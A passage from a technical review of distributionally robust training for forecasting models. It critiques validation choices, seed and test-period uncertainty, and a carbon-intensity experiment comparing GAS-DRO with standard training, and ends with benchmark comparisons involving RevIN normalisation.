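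Jeong and colleagues also tried their weights on image classifiers trained on school yearbook photographs from before 1970 and tested on later ones. Refitting the last layer with the first kind of weights raised ERM's accuracy from 80.9 to 84.0 per cent, while group DRO's went from 76.4 to 76.2 per cent. The comparison has no version refitted with equal weights, so some of ERM's improvement may come from the refitting itself. The accuracies before refitting also had standard deviations of more than three percentage points across three seeds.

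The augmentation control separates the effect of the worst-case search from that of the synthetic data it produces. In Wen and Yang's experiments with D-DRO, this control is a forecaster fine-tuned by ordinary error minimisation on windows from a diffusion model. If a generative DRO method beats the plain forecaster but not this control, the synthetic data are enough to explain the improvement.

Group DRO should also be compared with ERM that uses balanced sampling from the groups. On the toxic-comment detection task in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, group DRO classified 70.0 per cent of comments correctly in the worst group, compared with 56.0 per cent for ERM. But two methods that do not minimise a worst case reached 65.6 and 66.3 per cent, and *WILDS* attributes their gains to sampling the minority groups more often. Balanced sampling might therefore explain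 about 10 points of group DRO's 14-percentage-point gain over ERM.

### Choosing the budget and other settings

Researchers usually train a robust model with several budgets and keep the version that does best on validation data. The choice of validation data can determine whether the robust model beats the standard one.

Choosing the budget by average error on in-distribution validation data (held-out windows from the training period) favours small budgets. In the earlier two-regime example with plenty of data, this rule selects a budget of zero, which makes the robust forecaster identical to the standard one. A researcher might then conclude that DRO makes no difference, even though the selected forecaster does not use it.

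The type of validation split matters even without worst-case training. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared validation on later periods with validation on held-out series, for forecasters trained on many series at once. Validation on later periods gave the best or second-best estimate of error in each of three runs, but almost every version of series-wise validation led to better final forecasts. An accurate estimate of error therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice of model.

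Worst-domain validation selects the model with the lowest error in its worst region, season or other domain. This matches the aim of group DRO, but it relies on the least accurate estimates, because each domain has only part of the validation data.

Another option is to validate on data whose shift differs from the test set's. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a version that holds out each training domain in turn and averages the results. This suits forecasts for new places. For forecasts of later periods, the validation data can come from between the training and test periods. One *WILDS* task, for instance, trains models on satellite images from before 2013, validates them on images from 2013 to 2015, and tests them on images from 2016 onward. The final models can be retrained with the validation years included, as long as both methods receive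 the same data.

Validation data from the test distribution reveal the shift, even if they share no windows with the test set. Suppose regime B's share in the two-regime example rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Validating on the test distribution then selects the budget suited to 50 per cent, and DRO outperforms ERM. If the share stays at 10 per cent, it selects a budget of zero, and the two methods perform equally. Apart from sampling error, DRO tuned this way cannot do worse than ERM, because ERM is DRO with a budget of zero. Without this information DRO can do worse, as it did in that example when the shift was smaller than expected.

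The problem remains even when both methods have the same access. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of time series under shift, measures the effect of this access on a synthetic classification task. Low frequencies in each signal predict its label well in the training domains but point to the wrong label in the test domain. High frequencies are somewhat less accurate in training but equally reliable in every domain. The table gives the accuracy of ERM, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for relations that hold in all training domains.

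| Validation data | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 9.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Test domain | 12.1% | 21.5% | 58.8% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. When validated on the training domains, all three methods rely on the low frequencies and fail. Validating on the test domain instead identifies IRM settings that avoid this, but no ERM setting does.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-distribution selection a valid way to compare methods. They recommend that researchers who use it anyway label the results and limit access to the test domain. *Moment Alignment* disagrees, arguing that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a small amount of target data. This is reasonable for a new hospital or region, but if such data exist, the standard forecaster could also train on them. When the target is a future period,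 the data do not exist yet.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* found that tuning on the test set raised accuracy but barely changed the ranking of models. For 35 of 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, the average increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs. However, the paper compared architectures, and tuning on test data can change the ranking when a setting trades accuracy on familiar data for accuracy under a particular shift, as a DRO budget does. This happened in the *WOODS* task.

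Another *WOODS* experiment illustrates worst-domain validation. The task is to recognise emotions in conversations from speech, video and text. Most of its 11 domains are changes in a speaker's emotion, such as from neutral to angry, and all 11 occur in both training and testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the reported error in brackets.

| Selection rule | ERM, worst domain | Group DRO, worst domain | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
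|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 57.75 (1.85) | 56.11 (1.19) | 69.12 (0.36) | 69.21 (0.75) |
| Best worst domain | 56.33 (2.76) | 58.79 (1.00) | 69.85 (0.03) | 70.08 (0.86) |

On the worst domain, ERM is 1.64 points ahead under the first rule and 2.46 points behind under the second. But if the reported errors are independent standard errors, these differences have standard errors of 2.2 and 2.9 points, so neither is reliable evidence that one method is better.

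The small domains add to the uncertainty. The rarest changes of emotion form one domain with 19 validation utterances, and the nine common changes have 196 between them. With 20 utterances and a true accuracy of 58 per cent, measured accuracy has a standard error of 11 points, so choosing a model by its worst domain depends heavily on chance. In the benchmark's one forecasting task, Australian electricity demand, worst-domain validation raised the root mean squared error in the worst domain from 397 to 404 for ERM and from 409 to 424 for group DRO.

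### ERM as a strong baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed early on how strong a carefully tuned baseline can be. They used their benchmark, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They tried 20 random settings per method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

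When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz validated on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on unseen domains and group DRO 65.5 per cent. Three quarters of the difference came from a single dataset. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules. Their ERM also exceeded the best published results on four datasets, probably because of a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that some competing methods might overtake ERM with the same improvements.

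*WILDS* reached a similar result on ten datasets of images, text, molecules and code. ERM did better than group DRO on nine of them. The exception was toxic comment detection, which tested accuracy on groups that were present but rare in training, the kind of shift group DRO addresses. Most of the other tasks involved new domains, such as hospitals or countries absent from the training data.

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that ERM benefits from large differences between training domains. In its regression example, the target y depends on a reliable input z₁ and on noise with variance b. A second input, z₂, equals y plus noise with variance c, so it helps predict y but does not cause it. ERM gives z₂ a coefficient of b/(b + c). If c is much larger than b, the model relies almost entirely on z₁ and remains accurate when z₂ becomes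 misleading.

Zheng and Teng set b to 1 and trained one model on three domains with c equal to 1, 2 and 3, and another on 30 domains with c from 1 to 30. The second model was closer to the true relation, as they predicted. But with domains of equal size, ERM's coefficient for z₂ is b/(b + c̄), where c̄ is the average of c across domains. The coefficient is 0.33 for the first dataset and 0.06 for the second, and it would also be 0.06 if c were 15.5 in every domain. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of differences between domains from the effect of more noise.

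Zheng and Teng's image experiment is more direct. Models classify digits whose colour is linked to the label to a different degree in each domain. When the two training domains differed more, ERM's accuracy on an unseen domain rose from 28.3 to 49.5 per cent. This is still no better than guessing between the two classes, while IRM reached 57.4 per cent. Zheng and Teng tested only synthetic data, and note that the degree of shift is usually unknown in practice.

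*When Shift Happens* offers another explanation, hidden confounding, in which unobserved variables affect both the inputs and the outcome. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a related case in which some causes of the outcome are missing from the data. For example, electricity demand depends on how many people are at home, which a forecaster may not observe but can partly infer from road traffic. A method that uses only relations common to all training environments may discard traffic, while ERM keeps it. ERM then does better if traffic still indicates how many people are at home, but can do worse if remote working changes that relation.

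Careful tuning is not always enough for ERM. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in the association between labels and the source of the data. ERM's worst-group accuracy on shifted data never approached its in-distribution level during training, so even using the shifted data to choose when to stop would not have closed the gap. None of these studies is about forecasting. They justify taking ERM seriously as a baseline, but its strength on a particular forecasting problem still has to be measured.

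### Uncertainty in the comparison

Changing the random seed gives a model different starting weights and, after training, a slightly different error. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* attributes over 99 per cent of the variance in its results to architecture and very little to the seed. But a robust forecaster and its baseline share an architecture, so the difference between them can be small enough for seeds to matter. *AROpt* (2026), which proposes a training method for forecasters, reports standard deviations mostly below 0.005 in MSE and MAE across five seeds on weather data. In Hounie and colleagues' electricity experiment, the constant error bound changed the MSE by 0.004.

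Random seeds can affect results more under stress than on clean data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated its training and tuning with three seeds. Each architecture's clean MSE varied by at most 0.052. One of the robustness scores varied by no more than 0.118 in 18 of 20 cases, but by 2.113 for one architecture on Beijing air-quality data. The two measures are on different scales, but a single seed would have been misleading in that case.

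Comparing the models seed by seed can reduce this noise. Suppose the standard forecaster has MSEs of 0.200, 0.210 and 0.190 with three seeds, and the robust one has 0.195, 0.204 and 0.186. The robust model is better by 0.004 to 0.006 with every seed, and the average difference is 0.005, with a paired standard error of 0.0006. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give a standard error of 0.008, too large to show a clear difference. Pairing helps less if the two models' errors move together less closely across seeds than in this example, which may be the case in practice.

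Training with more seeds does not reduce the uncertainty from a limited test period. *Hopformer* (2026), which introduces another forecasting model, reports variation across seeds separately from variation across test windows. Variation across windows mainly reflects how hard different dates are to forecast. Because both models forecast the same dates, much of this variation cancels in the difference between their losses.

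The differences for neighbouring windows are still correlated. If the correlation is 0.95 between adjacent windows and decays geometrically, a standard error that ignores it is about one-sixth of the correct value.

A block bootstrap accounts for the dependence. A researcher first calculates the difference in loss for each test window, averaged over seeds, and divides the test period into consecutive blocks. The researcher then draws blocks at random, with replacement, until they fill a period of the original length, and averages the differences in them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form a confidence interval. *Hopformer* uses paired blocks of time with 10,000 draws.

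The blocks must be long enough to keep dependent windows together. When each window covers 96 past and 96 future hours, windows that start less than eight days apart share readings, so two-week blocks are a reasonable minimum. A year of test data contains 26 such blocks, but three months contain only six, which is too few for a reliable interval.

Significance tests can greatly reduce the number of series on which one model counts as better than another. *4Cast Lab* (2026) compared models selected by cross-validation with a simple benchmark, usually a forecast of no change, on 59 series from the M4 forecasting competition. At one horizon, the selected model had a lower test error in 69 per cent of the series, but the difference was significant in only 44 per cent. Running many tests, however, makes false positives more likely. With ten datasets and four horizons, 40 tests at the 5 per cent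 level would produce two false positives on average even if the methods were equally good, so the threshold has to be stricter.

Comparisons should report average and worst-domain errors together, because a robust method may improve one while worsening the other. They should also give the number of windows in each domain alongside the worst-domain figure. If 11 domains all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and each estimate has a standard error of five points, the lowest estimate will be about 52 per cent on average, so a model can appear to have a weak domain when it has none.

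## A worked case: carbon intensity in four electricity regions

The carbon intensity of a grid is the mass of carbon dioxide it emits per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It falls when wind and solar supply more of the power and rises when coal and gas do. Data centres use carbon intensity forecasts to move flexible work to cleaner hours.

Wen and Yang tested D-DRO on carbon intensity forecasts in October 2025. Their longer paper of February 2026 renames the method GAS-DRO, reports the same errors for it, and adds two more robust methods for comparison. The experiment suits a close reading because it compares a standard forecaster, an augmentation control and five robust methods, all with the same architecture, and the results include every model's error on every test set.

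### The forecasting task

The data are hourly readings for 2021 to 2024 from Electricity Maps, a platform that publishes data on power systems. The training set has 438 sequences from one Californian grid in 2023 and 2024. Each of the 14 test sets has 312 sequences from one region and one year. They cover California in 2021 and 2022, and Texas, Queensland and Britain in all four years. The forecaster reads a stretch of past values and predicts the next one.

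Two years contain 17,544 hourly readings, so 438 training sequences amount to one every 40 hours. The test sets have about one every 28 hours. Neither version of the paper explains the difference or gives the length of a sequence. Starting a sequence at every hour would have given more than 17,000 for training, though they would have overlapped heavily.

Every model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. Each has two layers, with 128 and 64 units. If carbon intensity is the only input, each model has about 116,000 parameters, or roughly 265 per training sequence.

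### Results on the fourteen test sets

The table gives each model's average error over the 14 sets, its error on the worst set, and its training time on one graphics processor. Queensland 2023 is the worst set for every model.

| Model | Average MSE | Reduction from standard | Worst-set MSE | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0450 | – | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 24.0% | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
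| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 36.1% | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Augmentation control | 0.0271 | 39.7% | 0.0834 | 130 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 42.5% | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 48.9% | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| GAS-DRO (diffusion) | 0.0163 | 63.7% | 0.0509 | 1,897 |

On all 14 sets, GAS-DRO has the lowest error and the standard forecaster has the highest. Wen and Yang attribute GAS-DRO's lead to worst-case windows that are both difficult and realistic, and the weaker results of KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO to the limits of their ambiguity sets.

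The augmentation control, fine-tuned on windows generated by a diffusion model without a worst-case step, does better than both of these methods. Its average error is 0.0179 lower than the standard forecaster's, and GAS-DRO's is another 0.0108 lower. About 62 per cent of GAS-DRO's total improvement can therefore be achieved without robust training.

In the February paper, Wen and Yang credit the diffusion model and the worst-case step with a gain of 39.7 per cent each, because each step lowers the error remaining before it by that share. In their conference slides, they credit the worst-case step with "an additional 24%", which is the same reduction measured as a share of the standard forecaster's error. Both figures are correct, but the one in the slides is easier to compare with the total of 63.7 per cent.

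### How the gain varies with the shift

If GAS-DRO's advantage came mainly from robustness to shift, it should be small where the test data resemble the training data and larger where they do not. Wen and Yang report the Wasserstein distance between each test set and the training set, so this can be checked. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published errors and do not appear in either paper.

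| Test set | Distance | Standard MSE | Control MSE | GAS-DRO MSE | GAS-DRO's reduction from standard | GAS-DRO's reduction from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 2022 | 0.0240 | 0.0183 | 0.0078 | 0.0047 | 74% | 40% |
| Britain 2024 | 0.0419 | 0.0285 | 0.0172 | 0.0119 | 58% | 31% |
| Britain 2023 | 0.0666 | 0.0311 | 0.0164 | 0.0100 | 68% | 39% |
| Texas 2024 | 0.1206 | 0.0379 | 0.0224 | 0.0158 | 58% | 29% |
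| Texas 2023 | 0.1207 | 0.0319 | 0.0162 | 0.0106 | 67% | 35% |
| California 2021 | 0.1213 | 0.0238 | 0.0093 | 0.0054 | 77% | 42% |
| Britain 2022 | 0.1255 | 0.0360 | 0.0172 | 0.0105 | 71% | 39% |
| Britain 2021 | 0.1359 | 0.0340 | 0.0158 | 0.0094 | 72% | 41% |
| Texas 2021 | 0.1417 | 0.0382 | 0.0160 | 0.0093 | 76% | 42% |
| Texas 2022 | 0.1581 | 0.0312 | 0.0123 | 0.0076 | 76% | 38% |
| Queensland 2023 | 0.2033 | 0.0946 | 0.0834 | 0.0509 | 46% | 39% |
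| Queensland 2024 | 0.2171 | 0.0887 | 0.0766 | 0.0450 | 49% | 41% |
| Queensland 2022 | 0.2782 | 0.0667 | 0.0352 | 0.0192 | 71% | 45% |
| Queensland 2021 | 0.3054 | 0.0696 | 0.0339 | 0.0186 | 73% | 45% |

The standard forecaster's error tends to rise with distance. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the sets on the two measures and ranges from −1 to 1, is about 0.80. But the correlation between distance and GAS-DRO's percentage reduction in error is only 0.04. GAS-DRO cuts the error by 74 per cent even on California 2022, the least shifted set. That set's distance from the training data is small, only a little more than twice the 0.0103 that Wen and Yang report between the training data and its reconstruction by DRAGEN's autoencoder.

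The absolute gain does grow with distance, with a correlation of 0.94. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that cut the standard forecaster's error by the same percentage in every region would also gain most where that error was largest.

The correlation of 0.04 needs caution too, because it depends heavily on Queensland in 2023 and 2024, where GAS-DRO's percentage reduction is smallest. Without the four Queensland sets, the correlation is 0.55. The sets are also far from independent, since several come from the same grid and all 14 results for a method appear to come from a single trained model.

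Wasserstein DRO's reduction more clearly tends to shrink as distance grows, with a correlation of −0.69. The reduction is 60 per cent on California 2022, 18 per cent on Queensland 2021 and 7 per cent on Queensland 2023 and 2024. If the method protected against shift, the reduction would grow with distance. KL-DRO's reduction is also larger on California 2022 (53 per cent) than on average (36 per cent).

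The comparison between GAS-DRO and the control is more favourable to robust training. GAS-DRO's error is 29 to 45 per cent lower than the control's, and the reduction tends to rise with distance (correlation 0.58). In Queensland in 2023 and 2024, the control is only 12 to 14 per cent better than the standard forecaster, and most of GAS-DRO's improvement comes on top of that. Something in GAS-DRO's training therefore helps on these sets beyond what the control's synthetic data provide. But GAS-DRO's error is also 40 per cent lower than the control's on California 2022, so most of this advantage does not depend on a large shift in the distribution of values.

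Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to error. Queensland 2021 is the furthest from that data but has a much lower error than Queensland 2023. Concept drift, which a distance between values does not measure, could explain this.

### Adding noise to the test sets

Wen and Yang repeated the test with three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each value. Perlin noise varies smoothly along the series. Cutout replaces 30 per cent of each sequence with the value 1. GAS-DRO again had the lowest average error in all three tests. Its error was 48 per cent below the standard forecaster's with Gaussian noise, 76 per cent below with Perlin noise and 78 per cent below with cutout.

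These percentages include the lead that GAS-DRO had before the noise. Subtracting each model's original error shows how much the noise itself added.

| Model | Original average MSE | Added by Gaussian noise | Added by Perlin noise | Added by cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0450 | 0.0097 | 0.0277 | 0.0332 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0096 | 0.0315 | 0.0357 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 | 0.0137 |
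| Augmentation control | 0.0271 | 0.0102 | 0.0034 | 0.0048 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0108 | 0.0015 | 0.0048 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0119 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |

Gaussian noise adds about 0.01 to every model's error. This equals the variance of the noise (0.1 squared), as one would expect if the noise also altered the values to be forecast. GAS-DRO's error rises slightly more than any other model's, although Wen and Yang suggest that it and the control hold up well here because diffusion models are built on Gaussian noise. Its lead shrinks in percentage terms only because the errors being compared have risen by a similar amount. The added variance would also explain why Gaussian noise did the most damage when Wen and Yang varied the strength of the noise. At the highest setting, a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance alone is 0.04.

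The other two tests, Perlin noise and cutout, are better evidence of robustness. They hardly affect GAS-DRO, have a modest effect on the control and greatly increase the standard forecaster's error. Wasserstein DRO's error increases even more than the standard forecaster's. Wen and Yang attribute this to Wasserstein sets capturing small perturbations better than long, correlated ones.

Adding Perlin noise reduced GAS-DRO's errors on Queensland 2023 and 2024 by about a fifth, so the altered windows are not simply harder versions of the originals. On the other 12 sets, the noise increased error by 0.0026 for GAS-DRO, 0.0068 for the control and 0.0327 for the standard forecaster. The ranking is the same as in the overall averages, but GAS-DRO is more sensitive to the noise than its overall average suggests.

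The cutout results contain what looks like a copying error. Texas 2022 and Texas 2023 have identical figures, to four decimal places, for every model except DRAGEN. Correcting one of the 14 sets would probably not change the ranking.

### The budget and the generative model

A budget of 0.015 gave GAS-DRO the best average performance "over all validation datasets", and Wen and Yang tuned the other robust methods by the same criterion. They do not identify these datasets and describe only the Californian training set and the 14 test sets. Their plot of error against budget also includes the shifted data. If the validation data came from the test regions, Wen and Yang used information about the shift to choose the budgets. The standard forecaster has no budget to tune, so it could not benefit in the same way.

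KL-DRO's budget of 4 is very large if it limits the divergence in nats. The maximum divergence for 438 sequences is log 438, or 6.1 nats, and a budget of 4 is enough to put all the weight on the hardest eight. Within a batch of 64 the maximum is 4.2 nats, so nearly all the weight could fall on a single sequence. Such extreme reweighting would be unlikely to lower the error by more than half on nearly unshifted data. KL-DRO's extra training is a more plausible explanation for the drop.

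GAS-DRO's accuracy depends only moderately on the size of its diffusion model. Halving the model's width raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst-set error from 0.0509 to 0.0608. Wen and Yang conclude that a more expressive model describes the ambiguity set better. They also tried a variational autoencoder in place of the diffusion model. It had an average error of 0.0168 and the lowest worst-set error of all, 0.0463. It trained in about a quarter of the time and used less than half the graphics memory (5.8 gigabytes against 12.2). In this experiment, the autoencoder was therefore the better choice for a user who cares most about the worst region.

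### How much training each model received

According to the October version of the paper, all models start from the same LSTM, which Wen and Yang trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained the alternatives further.

| Model | Reported training after the first 100 epochs | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | – |
| Augmentation control | 30 epochs | One synthetic dataset, used 30 times |
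| GAS-DRO | 30 epochs | 15 synthetic datasets, each used twice |
| KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO | 100 epochs | Real sequences, reweighted or altered |

The shared starting point is good practice, but the standard forecaster appears to be that starting point, with no further training. Wen and Yang trained KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO for 100 more epochs so that they could reach their best performance. Neither version reports how the standard forecaster performs if its training also continues.

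The learning rate makes this more important. According to the October version, the forecasters in all baseline methods used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001. Taken literally, this includes the standard forecaster. With 438 sequences in batches of 64, an epoch has seven updates, and 100 epochs have 700. Adam usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so a parameter could move by about 0.007 in total. Common software initialises the weights of a 128-unit LSTM layer randomly between about −0.09 and 0.09, so the first 100 epochs would have left most weights close to their starting values.

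The paper does not give a separate learning rate for this first stage, so the rate may have been higher. But the later stage also suggests that the starting model had much left to learn. If each synthetic dataset is about as large as the training set, GAS-DRO's 30 epochs amount to about 210 updates at the same low rate, and these cut the error on California 2022 by 74 per cent.

The standard forecaster's error is also large for a forecast only one step ahead. The value of 1 in the cutout test suggests that the data lie roughly between 0 and 1, although neither version describes the scaling. On that scale, an MSE of 0.0183 corresponds to a typical error of 0.14, or 14 per cent of the range, compared with 7 per cent for GAS-DRO. Carbon intensity often changes gradually from hour to hour, so a forecast of no change would be a useful comparison and might beat the standard forecaster.

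The two versions also give different learning rates. The February version lists 0.0005 for Wasserstein DRO, 50 times the October figure. The rate for KL-DRO seems to have changed in the same way, although the text mistakenly attributes its settings to DRAGEN. Yet both methods have exactly the same errors in both versions on all 14 test sets. Such different rates would almost certainly change some of the errors in the fourth decimal place, so at least one description is probably wrong. The February paper links to source code, which is the natural place to look for the rates that produced the results.

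The training times probably leave out the shared first stage, and the control's time also seems to leave out the diffusion model. The control took 130 seconds, less than the standard forecaster's 143, even though it starts from a trained model and needs a diffusion model. KL-DRO took 149 seconds, which is about how long 100 epochs should take, not 200.

Part of the 39.7 per cent difference between GAS-DRO and the control could come from GAS-DRO's fresher data and not from the search for difficult windows. Wen and Yang call the comparison "fully fair" because both fine-tune for the same number of epochs. This is an important safeguard because it equalises the number of updates if the datasets are equally large, but it does not control for the difference in data.

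### Test years and chance

The forecasting experiment has no in-distribution test set, so it cannot measure how much robust training increases in-distribution error. The closest substitute is California 2022, where every robust method has a lower error than the standard forecaster. This could mean that robust training did not increase in-distribution error, or that the standard forecaster was poor. Errors on held-out sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 would help to decide between these explanations, especially if reported with the training error.

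No test set comes from a later period than the training data. The Californian sets come from the two years before it, and the other regions' sets come from the same years or earlier. The results therefore do not measure how well a model trained at the end of 2024 would have forecast 2025.

Neither version reports results for several random seeds or confidence intervals. GAS-DRO's lead over the standard forecaster is so large and consistent that sampling error in the test sets is unlikely to explain it. Smaller differences, such as the control's 0.0271 against P-DRO's 0.0259, could easily change in another run. In the workshop version, the algorithm also adds some randomness by picking one diffusion model at random from each inner loop and, at the end, returning a randomly chosen forecaster from those it produced.

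### An image test with an in-distribution column

The February paper also has a classification experiment that fills some of these gaps. Wen and Yang trained a small network with eight hidden units on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They tested it on the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images, on 7,291 digits from the US Postal Service (USPS) dataset, and on versions of both sets with Gaussian noise, Perlin noise or cutout. The ordinary MNIST test set is in-distribution, and the other seven sets are shifted.

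The table gives accuracy in per cent. The in-distribution cost is the accuracy lost and the shift gain is the accuracy added, both calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | MNIST | In-distribution cost | Seven shifted sets | Shift gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.63 | – | 58.7 | – |
| KL-DRO | 86.92 | −1.29 | 62.2 | 3.5 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 85.70 | −0.07 | 64.4 | 5.7 |
| GAS-DRO | 85.31 | 0.32 | 69.5 | 10.9 |
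| DRAGEN | 82.71 | 2.92 | 66.2 | 7.5 |
| Augmentation control | 79.02 | 6.61 | 64.3 | 5.7 |

GAS-DRO gains almost 11 points under shift and loses 0.32 points on ordinary images, a loss about the size of the standard error of one accuracy estimate with 10,000 images. DRAGEN also does well under shift but loses almost three points on ordinary images. DRAGEN came second in the forecasting experiment, but that experiment would not have revealed a similar loss.

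KL-DRO is the most accurate model on ordinary images but the least accurate of the four robust methods under shift. Its 1.29-point advantage is probably larger than sampling error, but it could still be luck because there was only one training run.

GAS-DRO and the standard model are practically equal on digits without a shift, whereas the standard forecaster's error on California 2022 is almost four times GAS-DRO's. One relevant difference is that all the image models, including the standard one, trained for 100 epochs in total. With training length matched, GAS-DRO's advantage without a shift disappears, but its advantage under shift remains. This fits the suspicion that the standard forecaster needed more training, but does not prove it, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

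The image test provides weaker evidence about the role of synthetic data. Its control only adds slight pixel noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to the training images, whereas GAS-DRO trains on images from a variational autoencoder and perturbs the autoencoder's compressed variables to make those images more varied. Wen and Yang argue that the gains come from the ambiguity set and not the generative model, because DRAGEN uses the same autoencoder and does worse. But the two methods use it differently, so a control that trains on varied samples from the untuned autoencoder is still needed. The existing control's results are also puzzling. Training with such slight noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6.6 points but raised it by 15.8 points on images with 20 times as much noise.

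### Which explanation fits

Three explanations could account for the forecasting results, and more than one may be true. One is that the standard forecaster was under-trained. This fits the broadest pattern in the results, in which very different methods all reduce the error on every test set, including the least shifted one. These methods have further training in common. Under-training also fits the low learning rate and the large error one step ahead.

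The synthetic or altered data may also help by regularising the network. A network with 116,000 parameters can easily overfit 438 sequences, and such data would then improve its forecasts with or without a shift. Training the standard forecaster for longer on the original data would distinguish overfitting from under-training, because its test error should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

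Robustness best explains why Perlin noise and cutout have little effect on GAS-DRO, and it may explain why GAS-DRO's lead over the control grows somewhat with distance. It does not explain the 74 per cent reduction on California 2022 well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that GAS-DRO produced the best forecaster of the seven than that worst-case training was the reason.

The most informative missing experiment would continue training a standard forecaster from the shared starting point for 30 and for 100 epochs, with a tuned learning rate. A second version should also tune weight decay. The control should get a new synthetic dataset from the untuned diffusion model every two epochs, as often as GAS-DRO gets one. All of these models, including GAS-DRO, should be trained with several seeds and tested on held-out California data from 2023 and 2024. A test set from 2025 would show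 whether the ranking holds on later data.

All of this would take little computing time. At the reported speeds, ten runs of GAS-DRO would take a little over five hours on one graphics processor, and ten runs of the standard forecaster with 100 extra epochs would take less than an hour.

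## Results on public forecasting benchmarks

Many forecasting papers test on the same few public series, which allows robust training to be compared with simpler remedies for distribution shift. In the most direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested their own method, ShifTS, against plain ERM and ten other approaches, all with the same neural forecaster, Crossformer.

The series are the weekly share of patients with influenza-like illness, daily exchange rates, and hourly temperatures of electricity transformers in two Chinese counties (ETTh1 and ETTh2). The table gives the MSE averaged over four horizons, which run from 24 to 60 weeks for influenza and from 96 to 720 steps for the others. The last two columns show the change from plain ERM.

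| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM with RevIN | Change with group DRO | Change with RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 3.705 | 2.285 | 0.815 | −38% | −78% |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.475 | +0.2% | −42% |
| ETTh1 | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.085 | +9% | −67% |
| ETTh2 | 0.937 | 1.150 | 0.205 | +23% | −78% |

Compared with standard training, group DRO has lower error on influenza, about the same error on exchange rates and higher error on both transformer series. RevIN reduces error on all four, and its reduction on influenza is about twice as large as group DRO's. The test windows come from later periods than the training windows, so these results reflect whatever shift occurred between them and do not show how much accuracy either method loses on unshifted data.

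### How RevIN works

RevIN normalises each window using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own lookback, so the network receives (x − μ)/σ in place of each value x. The network forecasts a value v on this scale, and the final forecast is μ + σv. The original version also applies a learned scale and shift after normalising and undoes them before computing μ + σv.

The table shows these steps applied to two invented windows of electricity demand, in gigawatts. The second window represents a later year with higher and more variable demand.

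| Step | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback | 30, 34, 30, 34 | 36, 42, 36, 42 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 32 and 2 | 39 and 3 |
| Input to the network | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Output of the network | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Final forecast | 30, 34 | 36, 42 |

The network receives the same input both times, so it has to learn the alternating pattern only once. Without RevIN, a network trained on demand between 30 and 34 gigawatts would have to extrapolate to 42.

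More generally, if every value in a window changes from x to ax + b, with a > 0, the forecast changes in the same way and the MSE is multiplied by a². Group DRO does not protect against higher demand in this way, because mixtures of past groups contain only levels already in the record.

RevIN does not help with a change that begins after the lookback. If a cold spell raises the next two values in the later year to 45 and 51, the forecast is still 36 and 42, and the MSE is 81. Normalising also removes the level from the input, which is a disadvantage when the level helps predict future values. Influenza is more likely to decline soon from a high level than from a low one, but after normalisation, lookbacks with the same shape are identical even if their levels differed.

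The choice of datasets also favours normalisation. Zhao and colleagues left out the popular Traffic, Electricity and Weather series because their distributions are nearly constant over time. RevIN would probably make less difference on those series.

### Robust methods after normalisation

Some newer forecasters already normalise each window, including PatchTST, a neural network that processes a series in short segments. Averaged over the same horizons, PatchTST trained by plain ERM has an MSE of 0.762 on influenza, 0.518 on exchange rates, 0.093 on ETTh1 and 0.217 on ETTh2. It beats Crossformer with group DRO on every dataset, and its error on influenza is a third as large. The two networks differ in other ways, so normalisation may not explain the whole gap. Still, changing the network would have improved influenza forecasts far more than changing the objective.

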